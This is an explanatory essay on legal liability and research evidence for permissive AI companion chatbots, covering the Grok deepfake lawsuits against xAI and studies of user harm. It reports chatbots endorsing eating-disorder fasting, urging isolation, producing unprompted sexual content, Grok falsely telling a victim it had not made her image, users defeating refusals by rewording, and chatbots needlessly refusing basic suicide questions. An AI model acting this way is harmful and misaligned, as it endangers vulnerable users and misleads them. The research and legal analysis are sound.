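Tech Justice Law argues from fairness instead of cost. It holds that conduct that would be illegal or dangerous for a human should not escape the law because software carried it out. Garcia made this argument about her son's case, saying that an adult who had sent him the same sexual messages would be in prison. The comparison conveys how serious the messages were, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for them. A human sender knows what he has written, but a company may not know about a particular message, so someone still has to show what the company knew or should have foreseen.

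### What long-term users say

The cheapest-preventer argument assumes that users can't easily protect themselves. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn recruited 20 adults from Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship and asked them in November 2025 about their experiences. The participants had used companions for between four months and five years, on services including Replika, Nomi.AI, Character.AI, ChatGPT and Grok.

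One participant had been using a Nomi.AI companion to work through emotions when it began expressing a lactation fetish unprompted. The participant tried customer support and tips from Reddit, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Another had lasting nightmares after companions introduced language about sexual violence without warning. Others kept using their companions even after recognizing that they had become dependent.

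A few participants described what happened when people complained. The former Nomi.AI user recalled a lead developer telling customers on forums that they must have prompted the behavior themselves, and said critical posts disappeared. A Replika moderator sent another participant a "wall of legalese" and suggested the participant had tried to trick the chatbot past its restrictions. A third had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month.

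Despite these bad experiences, participants didn't come to support strict rules. One backed age limits but objected to OpenAI's plan to use an outside identity-checking company, which would attach names and birth dates to accounts. Another, who worked with teenagers, doubted that age checks would stop them from finding a way in, saying "Teenagers always do". One participant wanted intervention in cases of suicide or pedophilia but opposed guardrails that "neuter the personality of the AI". Another found that a refused request often went through after about five tries, and concluded that the company must know this.

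Eom and colleagues accepted these accounts without trying to verify them, and a sample of 20 people can't show how common any problem is. The sample also leaves out most people who quit, including those who quit because of severe harm. It probably leans toward people who like companion chatbots, so their complaints are more notable and their opposition to heavy restrictions is less surprising.

### Objections and replies

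Defenders of companion chatbots say that most users are not harmed and many benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence mixed: some studies associate heavy use with loneliness and dependence, while others find reduced loneliness or no measurable effect. Huntington notes that New York State's Office for the Aging gives free AI companions to older adults, who report positive experiences.

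A product may be dangerous even if it rarely injures anyone. Most heaters with a faulty switch never start a fire, for example. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, Altman said that about 1,500 suicidal people may be talking to ChatGPT each week. That is a tiny share of its more than 800 million weekly users, but many people would be at risk if it answered them badly. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed any of them.

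This reply works best when a company can remove the dangerous feature and keep the benefit. For example, few lonely people would miss messages urging them to stay online. Memory and warmth are harder cases, because they may both comfort users and make them dependent.

Restrictions can also hurt people who already rely on a companion. When ChatGPT switched to a safety mode, with a changed tone and a blue badge, one of Eom and colleagues' participants said they "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling." Another described a model change as having a companion "ripped out of my arms". ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) warns that a ban would cut young people off from support available around the clock.

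Advocates of protection can answer that a company owes a careful way out to users whose reliance it encouraged. Eom and colleagues suggest examining how companies notify users of major model changes and how users can appeal disruptive safety interventions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, proposes letting users control what a chatbot remembers, take their data elsewhere and get emotional and technical help with leaving. These measures would make a gradual restriction easier on users, but they would help much less if a ban removed someone's companion overnight.

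The third objection is that liability would lead to blanket refusals. A company that is liable for harmful answers, but not for withholding useful ones, has a reason to refuse anything risky. A cautious lawyer might tell it to stop helping novelists write about suicide. Some participants in Eom and colleagues' study already suspected that companies designed guardrails more to limit liability or for appearances than to protect users' wellbeing.

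The size of this danger depends on the kind of liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that negligence law weighs the foreseeable risk and the gravity of the harm against the burden of the safeguards. A company can therefore argue that a useful answer was worth a small risk. That argument is weaker under a no-fault scheme, where the company pays even if its decision was sensible. Many of the critics' complaints are also about flattery, unprompted sexual content and pleas to stay, which a company can reduce without refusing any topic. But Mondaq reports that courts have not yet adopted a general theory of what chatbot companies owe their users, so it's hard to predict how companies would respond to one.

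### Bans and safer defaults

Critics of permissive design disagree about whether children should have companion chatbots at all. Nina Vasan, the director of Stanford Brainstorm, said that until safeguards improve, "kids should not be using them. Period", according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots 'failing the most basic tests'*. Bernstein supports keeping companions designed to simulate human relationships away from children, but she would call this a recall instead of a ban, since a manufacturer recalls an unsafe product until a redesigned version meets safety standards. She would also require companies to show that new companions are safe and get approval before launching them. Currently, critics have to show that a companion is harmful. Safety would be hard to show while the evidence remains so mixed.

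Others would keep the products on the market with safer settings. Garcia asked Congress to prohibit "romantic or sensual" output to children and to require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of 248,830 Reddit posts, suggests stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic partners than for other companions. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose considers bans, age verification and content restrictions ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation.

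Safer settings protect children only if they work. In October 2026 Common Sense Media found that some of the guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended and that the product posed an "unacceptable risk", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Technology companies were also trying to write state rules that exempted some of their key products, according to McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026). Teenagers who get around bans may end up using less cautious services.

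Hardly anyone quoted here wants a ban for adults, and Huntington observes that the public accepts rules for minors more readily than for adults. Safer defaults could still apply to adults without denying them much. A companion could start without flirtation, unprompted messages or pleas to stay, and adults who wanted any of these could turn them on.

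## The case for holding the user responsible, and the Grok image lawsuits

Safer default settings protect people who never wanted anything risky, but they do little to stop a man who keeps rewording his request until a chatbot makes sexual pictures of a girl he knows. The third view is that he should answer for the harm, because he chose the girl, found her photograph and asked for the pictures.

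Hardly anyone disputes the user's guilt, but people disagree about whether it clears the company that supplied the software. The answer matters a great deal to xAI, because people have sued it in several courts over images in which Grok undressed them.

### xAI's suit against a user

In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in federal court in Texas, alleging that he used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to Brittain's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). Harwood had not publicly responded to the suit when The Next Web covered it in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026).

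xAI's complaint describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports. On this view Grok is like a camera or a photo editor. People use it for countless harmless things, and its maker doesn't choose the subject of any picture. The complaint also describes a lot of effort on Harwood's part. He allegedly opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts, and when Grok refused them he changed the wording and tried again. Somebody who does that can hardly say he thought it was allowed.

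The same message was in the terms of service, which forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualizing children, according to passages quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

Much of American law already holds the user responsible. Baldocchi (2026) explains in *Defective by Design* that victims of sexual deepfakes have usually been able to sue only the individual offender, because Section 230 protects platforms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law, lets prosecutors charge individuals over such images but gives victims no damages. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 and sent to the House, would let victims collect between $150,000 and $250,000 from people who knowingly make or share them. Congress requires less of platforms, which must remove the images under the 2025 law.

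Holding users responsible also requires catching them. xAI told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that collects such reports. It said these had led to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports. The true rate may be higher, since several reports can concern one person and investigations take time. But by July, the arrests xAI cited covered only a small share of the people it was reporting.

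xAI wants damages from Harwood and a permanent ban on his using its services. It also wants him to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue the company, relying on an indemnity clause in the terms. An indemnity settles who bears a cost between the two parties to a contract. It wouldn't stop a victim from suing xAI, and a company that was sure victims could never win would have less need of one.

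To show that Harwood was a determined wrongdoer, xAI has to show in its complaint that its safeguards worked and that he then got past them by rephrasing. Tech Brew contrasts the case with a 2024 suit in which Microsoft accused a cybercrime ring of stealing access keys and hacking its image generator. Nothing suggests that Harwood hacked Grok. If the allegations are true, he is plainly to blame, but they also suggest, awkwardly for xAI, that an ordinary person with enough patience could get this material out of Grok.

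### From "spicy" mode to the January surge

Most people who misused Grok seem to have needed much less patience. xAI launched Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, on August 4, 2025, with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. Eleven days earlier, a senior employee had posted that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. These details come from Berger Montague's *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), a proposed class action complaint that draws on public posts and press reports.

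According to the same complaint, a reporter asked the new tool for images of Taylor Swift that August and got topless videos without requesting nudity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool is neutral, like a camera, and produces only what its user chooses.

On December 24, 2025, X let all its users edit images with Grok, a feature previously limited to paying users. Anyone could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly in reply. Baldocchi cites the detection company Copyleaks, which believes the trend of requesting sexual images began with adult performers asking for images of themselves. Other users then requested sexual images of people who had not consented, asking first for bikinis, then transparent bikinis, then sexual poses.

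According to Techdirt, Musk joined in by asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and replied "perfect" when it did. He was making fun of himself, not a stranger, but he also drew a lot of attention to what Grok would do.

There are two main estimates of how many images resulted. A New York Times review, which the class complaint cites, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 1.8 million of them most likely showed sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated about 3 million sexualized images over eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing xAI. The center based its totals on a statistical model, and it covered two more days than the Times and included men and children, which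 would make its total higher.

We can't tell from either figure how many images showed real people who had not consented. But even a small fraction of the lower figure would be far more than courts could handle through cases against individual users.

On January 8 xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. When other users asked Grok to undress people, it began replying with a link to buy a subscription. Researchers cited in the class complaint estimated that Grok was still making 1,500 images of undressed people an hour the next day. On January 14 Musk posted that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok, "Literally zero", and that it made images "only according to user requests" (Datta, 2026, *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI*). xAI then announced its block on sexualized edits of real people, but Baldocchi notes that the Associated Press found a free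 account in California could still make them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation that month and sent xAI a letter on January 16 demanding that it stop the creation of explicit images of children. A week later, attorneys general from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia jointly wrote to the company. Neither the investigation nor the letters establish that xAI broke the law. Virginia and Oregon filed lawsuits in November, according to Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). Regulators abroad also opened investigations, and xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026).

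### What the victims claim

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15. She alleges that Grok made images of her as a child in a string bikini and as an adult in sexually explicit poses. She also says that Grok promised to stop but then made many more images, and that xAI cut off her account's income. Her claims include negligence, unjust enrichment, and defective design, manufacture and marketing, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

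Her design claim matters most for the argument about users. Under New York law, as Baldocchi describes it, the plaintiff must show that the product was not reasonably safe as designed and that the design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. The jury also weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only one, so a jury could blame the people who typed the requests and still find against xAI.

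She has had little success so far. In January, a federal judge refused her request for an emergency order but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant an injunction, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

The proposed class action began on January 23 in federal court in San José, California. The first plaintiff, a South Carolina woman, had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on January 2. The next day she found that Grok had posted a version of her in a revealing bikini. She says that X first refused to take it down and removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it hadn't made the picture and couldn't edit images. She missed about five hours of unpaid work.

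One reason to sue as a class is that five hours' pay would not cover a lawyer. She seeks to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in a sexualized or revealing deepfake without their consent. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists design defect, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and intrusion into private affairs among her claims. She also relies on a California law against using a person's likeness to sell things, which allows at least $750 per person plus any profits from the use.

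To prove a design defect, her lawyers point to several safer designs:

- removing sexual and abusive images from the training data
- hiring outside experts to try to break the safeguards before release
- blocking prompts that ask for deepfakes
- checking each finished image before anyone sees it

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI and Google use such safeguards, whereas a published Grok system prompt gave the model "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions specified them. The plaintiffs go too far in claiming that each safeguard would have prevented the deepfakes, since filters miss some content, but an imperfect safeguard can still make a design safer.

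xAI's rivals provide evidence for both sides. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report, says that updates by Google and OpenAI in 2025 also let users strip people down to bikinis. So this kind of misuse was not peculiar to a chatbot with a permissive brand. By July 2026, however, both companies' chatbots refused NPR's request to "put her in a bikini", which suggests that a safer design was feasible.

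xAI's motions in the class action concerned names, timing and place. It tried to make the plaintiffs reveal their identities, but on July 30 the judge let them use pseudonyms because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, according to Kim's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026). It also asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to send it to Texas. He refused both requests on September 28, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. These rulings keep the case moving in California. They don't decide whether Grok was defective or whether xAI was careless.

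### The Tennessee teenagers and the third-party app

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California in March 2026. They allege that a man used real photographs of them, some taken from social media, to make sexual images and videos with an app on his phone.

He had also persuaded one of the girls to send him pictures of herself. He traded the results on Discord, Telegram and a file-sharing site for sexual material of other children, according to the law firm Lieff Cabraser, which represents the three. Police have since arrested him.

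The teenagers' claims rest partly on Masha's Law, which lets victims of child sexual exploitation sue for damages, and on a federal law against trafficking. They also accuse xAI of negligence, defective design and creating a public nuisance.

The app complicates the neutral-tool defense. The lawyers allege that xAI licensed its model to outside apps, made the images on its own servers and earned money from the arrangement. If so, xAI stayed involved after it sold the tool. But there was another company between xAI and the man, and xAI may never have dealt with him directly.

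In July the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. They now say the app relied on Stability AI's tools. They will probably have to show which company's model produced which images, which may be difficult. Stability AI's models are open-weight, so it generally can't see what users ask for. It told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards". Whether a model's supplier should pay for what others build with it is a separate question from whether the user's guilt frees everyone else of responsibility.

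Two more women joined the suit at the same time. One of them, a Wyoming woman whom the complaint calls Jane Doe 4, says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. She alleges that xAI sent NCMEC only one tip about him, which included none of the images Grok had made, and did not give the police his IP address despite several requests. xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment. NCMEC has said many companies' reports lack useful information because the law did not require companies to include it.

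This allegation is a problem for anyone who holds the user solely responsible and wants to leave the matter to the police. The company often has the records that identify the user, and if it doesn't hand them over, the user may never be held responsible.

### The fight over Texas

Since November 2024, X's terms have included a forum clause, which requires users to bring their lawsuits in northern Texas. xAI's terms also name courts there. In KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called X's choice "a form of judge shopping" because companies usually choose courts near their own facilities and X did not. X did not answer KQED's questions about its choice.

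St. Clair argued that X's terms don't cover her case because she is suing over images other people made of her, not over her own use of the site, as Fortune (2026) reported. But she had conceded seeing the terms, and in June a New York judge enforced the clause against her. In July the judge refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

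xAI has also sued her in Texas for breaking the terms by suing in New York. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). The judge in that case, Reed O'Connor, also received the Harwood suit.

Other people have kept their cases out of Texas. In August 2026 a California judge ruled on a privacy suit by Austin Skaggs, a Grok user, and decided that Grok's screens had not given him fair notice of any terms. The sign-up page mentioned them in gray text at the very bottom, well below the buttons. xAI described this as a prominent banner, and the judge answered that "calling something 'a prominent banner' does not make it so". PPC Land (2026) describes the ruling and the earlier ones that xAI cited:

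| Case | How the user learned of the terms | Forum clause |
|---|---|---|
| Eliza Labs v. X Corp. (October 2025) | Conceded seeing them | Enforced |
| Doe v. X Corp. (November 2025) | Banner over a month-long notice period, plus press coverage | Enforced |
| Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp. (November 2025) | Blue links between the buttons | Enforced |
| St. Clair v. X.AI (June 2026) | Conceded seeing them | Enforced |
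| Skaggs v. X.AI (August 2026) | Gray text at the bottom of the screen | Not enforced |

The class action over deepfakes depended on X's terms, not Grok's. xAI said that the three plaintiffs who used X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind users to later changes. The judge kept the case in California.

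The Skaggs ruling could also hurt xAI's case against Harwood. If Grok's terms were displayed too faintly to bind one user to a Texas court, another might argue that they can't make him pay the company's losses either. A Texas judge wouldn't have to follow the California ruling, and Harwood may have seen a different screen. Still, a company that wants to enforce its terms against users has good reason to make them tick a box to accept those terms.

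### Victims who agreed to nothing

The fourth plaintiff in the class action, whom the court papers call South Carolina Roe, apparently never used X. She learned in February 2026 that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to alter images of her as a minor so that they appeared to show the two of them after sex. He did not share the images on X.

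Roe's case is much harder for xAI than St. Clair's. The terms might make her father liable to the company, but they can't bind her, because she never agreed to them. She also didn't accept a risk in return for a useful product. She couldn't close the app, as a user who dislikes a chatbot can, and she had no way of knowing what her father was doing.

A defender of the third view can accept all this and reply that it is irrelevant, because the user's responsibility comes from what he did, not from what his victim signed. On Roe's account, her father wronged her, so she has a claim against him. This reply is fair, and it shows that the neutral-tool defense doesn't depend on the terms of service. But without them, xAI has to win on a harder argument, that a user's deliberate crime leaves the company with no duty to his victim.

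Under negligence law, a stranger's crime can relieve a careless company of liability for an injury, but usually not when the crime was the danger the company should have guarded against. For example, if a landlord ignores a broken front door after several burglaries, the landlord may have to pay the tenant for the next one, even though the burglar is guilty.

Practical reasons also support this rule. If only the user can be liable, many victims will have valid claims but be unable to collect damages. Jane Doe 4's stepfather died two days after police searched his devices and charged him, and other users may be anonymous, abroad or penniless.

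None of this makes the company responsible for every misuse. If a user spends weeks defeating strong safeguards, a jury could reasonably decide that the company had done enough. The argument for blaming only the user is strongest in that case and weakens as misuse gets easier. It is weaker for Grok because a user needed only one sentence to publicly ask it to put a stranger in a bikini.

### Whether advertising made misuse foreseeable

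Victims say that xAI had warning of the danger from its own advertising, as the landlord in the example had from burglaries. xAI had promised since 2023 that Grok would answer "spicy" requests that other systems reject, and until shortly before the class action it listed "Spicy Mode" among the benefits of a $30-a-month subscription. An employee boasted at the launch that the mode "can do nudity".

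These advertisements made it foreseeable that customers would ask for nudity. They are weaker evidence that xAI should have expected customers to undress real people in images. A company can sell erotic pictures of imaginary adults and block erotic pictures of anyone else, and many adults would want such a product.

The Taylor Swift videos are better evidence, because they showed in August 2025 that the mode would undress a real woman without being told to. xAI then had more than four months to act on this before it opened image editing to everyone on X. By January 8 it almost certainly knew of the problem, since it was changing the feature in response to the outcry. The case for foreseeability is stronger for an image from January 9 than for one from the previous August. The South Carolina woman's picture falls between those dates, about ten days after the wider release.

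Advertising might also matter by attracting people who intend to misuse the product. Jane Doe 4's complaint alleges that her stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. Her lawyer says the police told her this. The account is secondhand and the stepfather can no longer confirm it, but this is a plausible reason for an offender to choose one chatbot over another. If the plaintiffs can prove it, xAI would find it harder to argue that he would have made the same pictures without Grok.

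The plaintiffs' lawyers also argue that companies know permissiveness attracts customers. In 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual material out of the training data for one version of Stable Diffusion, and some users complained of "censorship". Researchers later found that this version was much less popular than the versions before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. These findings are consistent with the lawyers' allegation that the company loosened its safeguards to win back users, though Stability AI rejects any suggestion that safety is not a top priority.

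A judgment for xAI against Harwood could establish that he broke his contract, and perhaps that he owes the company money, but he and xAI could still both be responsible to the people in the pictures. A ruling would be more useful in a case like Roe's or the Tennessee teenagers', where the victim had no contract with xAI and a user plainly committed the act. The court would have to decide whether the user's crime broke the causal link between Grok's design and the harm.

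Only a final judgment that survived an appeal would come close to settling whether the user alone was to blame, and then only under that state's law. xAI could also win because Section 230 protects it or because Grok's images are not a "product", and the court might then never reach the question of blame.

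## Evidence on whether permissive chatbots cause harm

In the Grok image lawsuits, the fake picture is itself the injury. Harm from a conversation is rarely as clear. Someone who feels lonelier or better after a year with a companion chatbot might have changed in the same way without it.

People arguing about permissive chatbots tend to conflate three questions: whether the chatbots write harmful replies, whether their users end up worse off, and whether permissiveness is the reason. Even if the answer to the first two is yes, the reason may be something else. For example, a chatbot can miss a user's distress because it is bad at noticing distress, regardless of how often it refuses requests.

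Whether a chatbot causes harm also depends on what we compare it with. Knox and colleagues count people as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been with no companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A flirtatious chatbot that pleads with a lonely man to stay might leave him better off than having nobody to talk to, but worse off than a chatbot that didn't plead.

### Harmful replies

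*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with nine simulated users. Eight had a mental health condition, with one man and one woman for each of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and eating disorders. The ninth was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Language models drafted descriptions of the users, and a clinical psychologist reviewed them and picked the most suitable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then played each user in conversation with a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend.

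Each character first spent 40 exchanges getting acquainted with Replika, then raised a series of risky situations for about 15 turns each. The researchers collected 1,674 exchanges in all and classed 15.2 percent of Replika's replies as harmful. The rate depended heavily on the situation:

| Simulated user | Situation | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | Making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
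| Eating disorder | Pledging to restrict food | 56.2% |
| PTSD | Drinking or drug use | 56.2% |
| All nine | Risky sexual role play | 48.6% |
| Depression | Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Incel | Violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression | Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression | Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety | All four anxiety situations | 0% |

Most of the harmful replies were friendly. About 91 percent of what Replika wrote supported or echoed the user, and only 1.4 percent rejected what the user said or set a boundary. When a character who felt guilty about eating planned to fast the next day, Replika answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." It told a depressed character, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Replika may have safeguards for the most recognizable emergencies but few for harmful behavior that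 looks like self-discipline.

The researchers chose situations likely to provoke failures, so the 15.2 percent figure is not a rate for ordinary conversations. The rates for individual situations are also based on few replies, about 32 for each eating disorder situation. GPT-5 labeled the replies, and it agreed with the researchers on 86.8 percent of the 250 they checked by hand. But a labeler that called every reply safe would have been right about 85 percent of the time if harmful replies were about as common in that sample as overall.

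Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI and classified 35.7 percent of the replies as harmful, so the problem is not limited to Replika.

Real users may be less direct than these characters. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, scripted a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as deciding what to cook with pasta and an egg, in which the user drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They put all five hints in the last message in some runs and spread them across the conversation in others.

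Three community mental health support workers helped write the hints. Two of them then set the least that a good reply should do, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the person's safety before the task. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models:

| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | Suggested any support, hints spread out |
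|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |

Grok and GPT-5.5 each met the standard only 3 percent of the time when the hints were scattered, although only Grok of the two has a reputation for being permissive. Grok did worse on the easier test of suggesting any support at all, and in 57 percent of those conversations it didn't acknowledge the distress. But the researchers tested the models without a system prompt, so we can't infer from these results how Ani or any other persona would respond.

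A Claude model graded the replies and gave Claude models the best scores, which could reflect favoritism. One of the researchers independently scored 80 replies and agreed closely with the model's grades, so favoritism probably doesn't explain such large gaps in the scores.

More refusals would not necessarily fix these failures. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed the research for Crisis Text Line, a service that connects people in distress with human counselors. They report that companion chatbots tend to handle simulated teenage crises worse than general-purpose ones do. But they also describe chatbots that refused to answer "What is suicide?" and a study in which only 4 percent of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. None of the adults interviewed about using chatbots during a crisis had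 called a crisis line the chatbot suggested, and some had found the suggestion distressing.

### What happens to users

A harmful reply doesn't always hurt anyone, since the user may ignore it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, uses 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts to study how teenagers describe chatbots' effects on them. One user had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another woke to find the site down and had a panic attack, and a third kept paying because losing access felt unbearable. A user who told a chatbot they were underage said it continued to use sexual language.

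In other posts, users described how chatbots had helped them. One practiced romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to confess to a crush. Another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Someone who had relied on an app to manage their mental health lost access to it because of an age restriction.

These accounts can't show how common these experiences are. People choose whether to post, and those with dramatic experiences probably post more. The researchers also searched for words associated with attachment and overuse, and they told the software that selected quotations to favor passages about dependence and distress. They used a language model to guess which posts came from teenagers, and nobody verified the posters' ages.

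Polls are better at estimating how common an experience is. Peart and colleagues summarize a late 2025 poll of 2,000 adults by the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37 percent had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of those users, 66 percent found it beneficial and 20 percent said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11 percent said they had received harmful information about suicide and 9 percent said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These figures are self-reported, and people can overestimate or underestimate a chatbot's effect on them.

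Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or to something else, so that the groups start out alike. The best evidence of benefit is for immediate relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which participants' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and about 7.6 points less afterward. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as interacting with a human stranger.

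The same review covers two longer studies. In one, college students given a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students without it. In the other, texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had briefly met in person first, however, which may have helped.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, looked for effects that last beyond the conversation. They asked 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people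 in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

Studies that track people's own chatbot use over longer periods point slightly toward harm. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. That link was not significant on a broader measure of social connection, but feeling less connected on that measure did significantly predict more chatbot use later.

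*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no direct link with well-being at the end. It did predict heavy use a year later, and heavy users at that point spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. These indirect links were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends.

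A bigger problem is that 63 percent of participants didn't come back. People who had used Character.AI most intensively at the start were less likely to return, so the study may have lost many of the users we would worry about most. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction but acknowledge that it can't remove every bias.

Surveys taken at a single point in time have produced conflicting results about who benefits from companion chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that companion use in Guangzhou, China, was associated with lower loneliness, most strongly among those with the fewest human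 connections. Age, culture or the product might explain the difference.

Companion chatbots seem to bring the average adult brief comfort and little lasting change, good or bad. But a few people could be badly harmed without shifting the average much, and these studies were far too small to detect rare, severe harm. The largest gap in the evidence concerns teenagers. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide.

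### Whether permissiveness makes the difference

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned people a permissive or a restrictive version of the same chatbot and then measured harm. Researchers have run experiments on refusals, but to answer other questions. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants saw chatbots handle benign and malicious requests, then rated how satisfied, frustrated or disturbed they felt. These ratings may help companies write politer refusals, but they don't show whether refusing protects anyone from harm.

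The closest thing to a direct test varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models to make it more or less friendly. Its behavior ranged from cold and formal to joking, expressing emotion and claiming to have had experiences of its own. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five friendliness settings for short conversations every weekday for four weeks, and gave another 1,506 people just one conversation.

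The friendlier settings made people more attached. Compared with the colder ones, they raised sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points out of 100, and interest in future AI companionship by a similar amount. People found the friendly versions much more engaging at first, but most of this difference had disappeared by the twentieth conversation. Some participants came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder to leave it, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependency. The friendly settings produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people.

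Even so, a month with a friendlier chatbot made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect on emotional health over that period.

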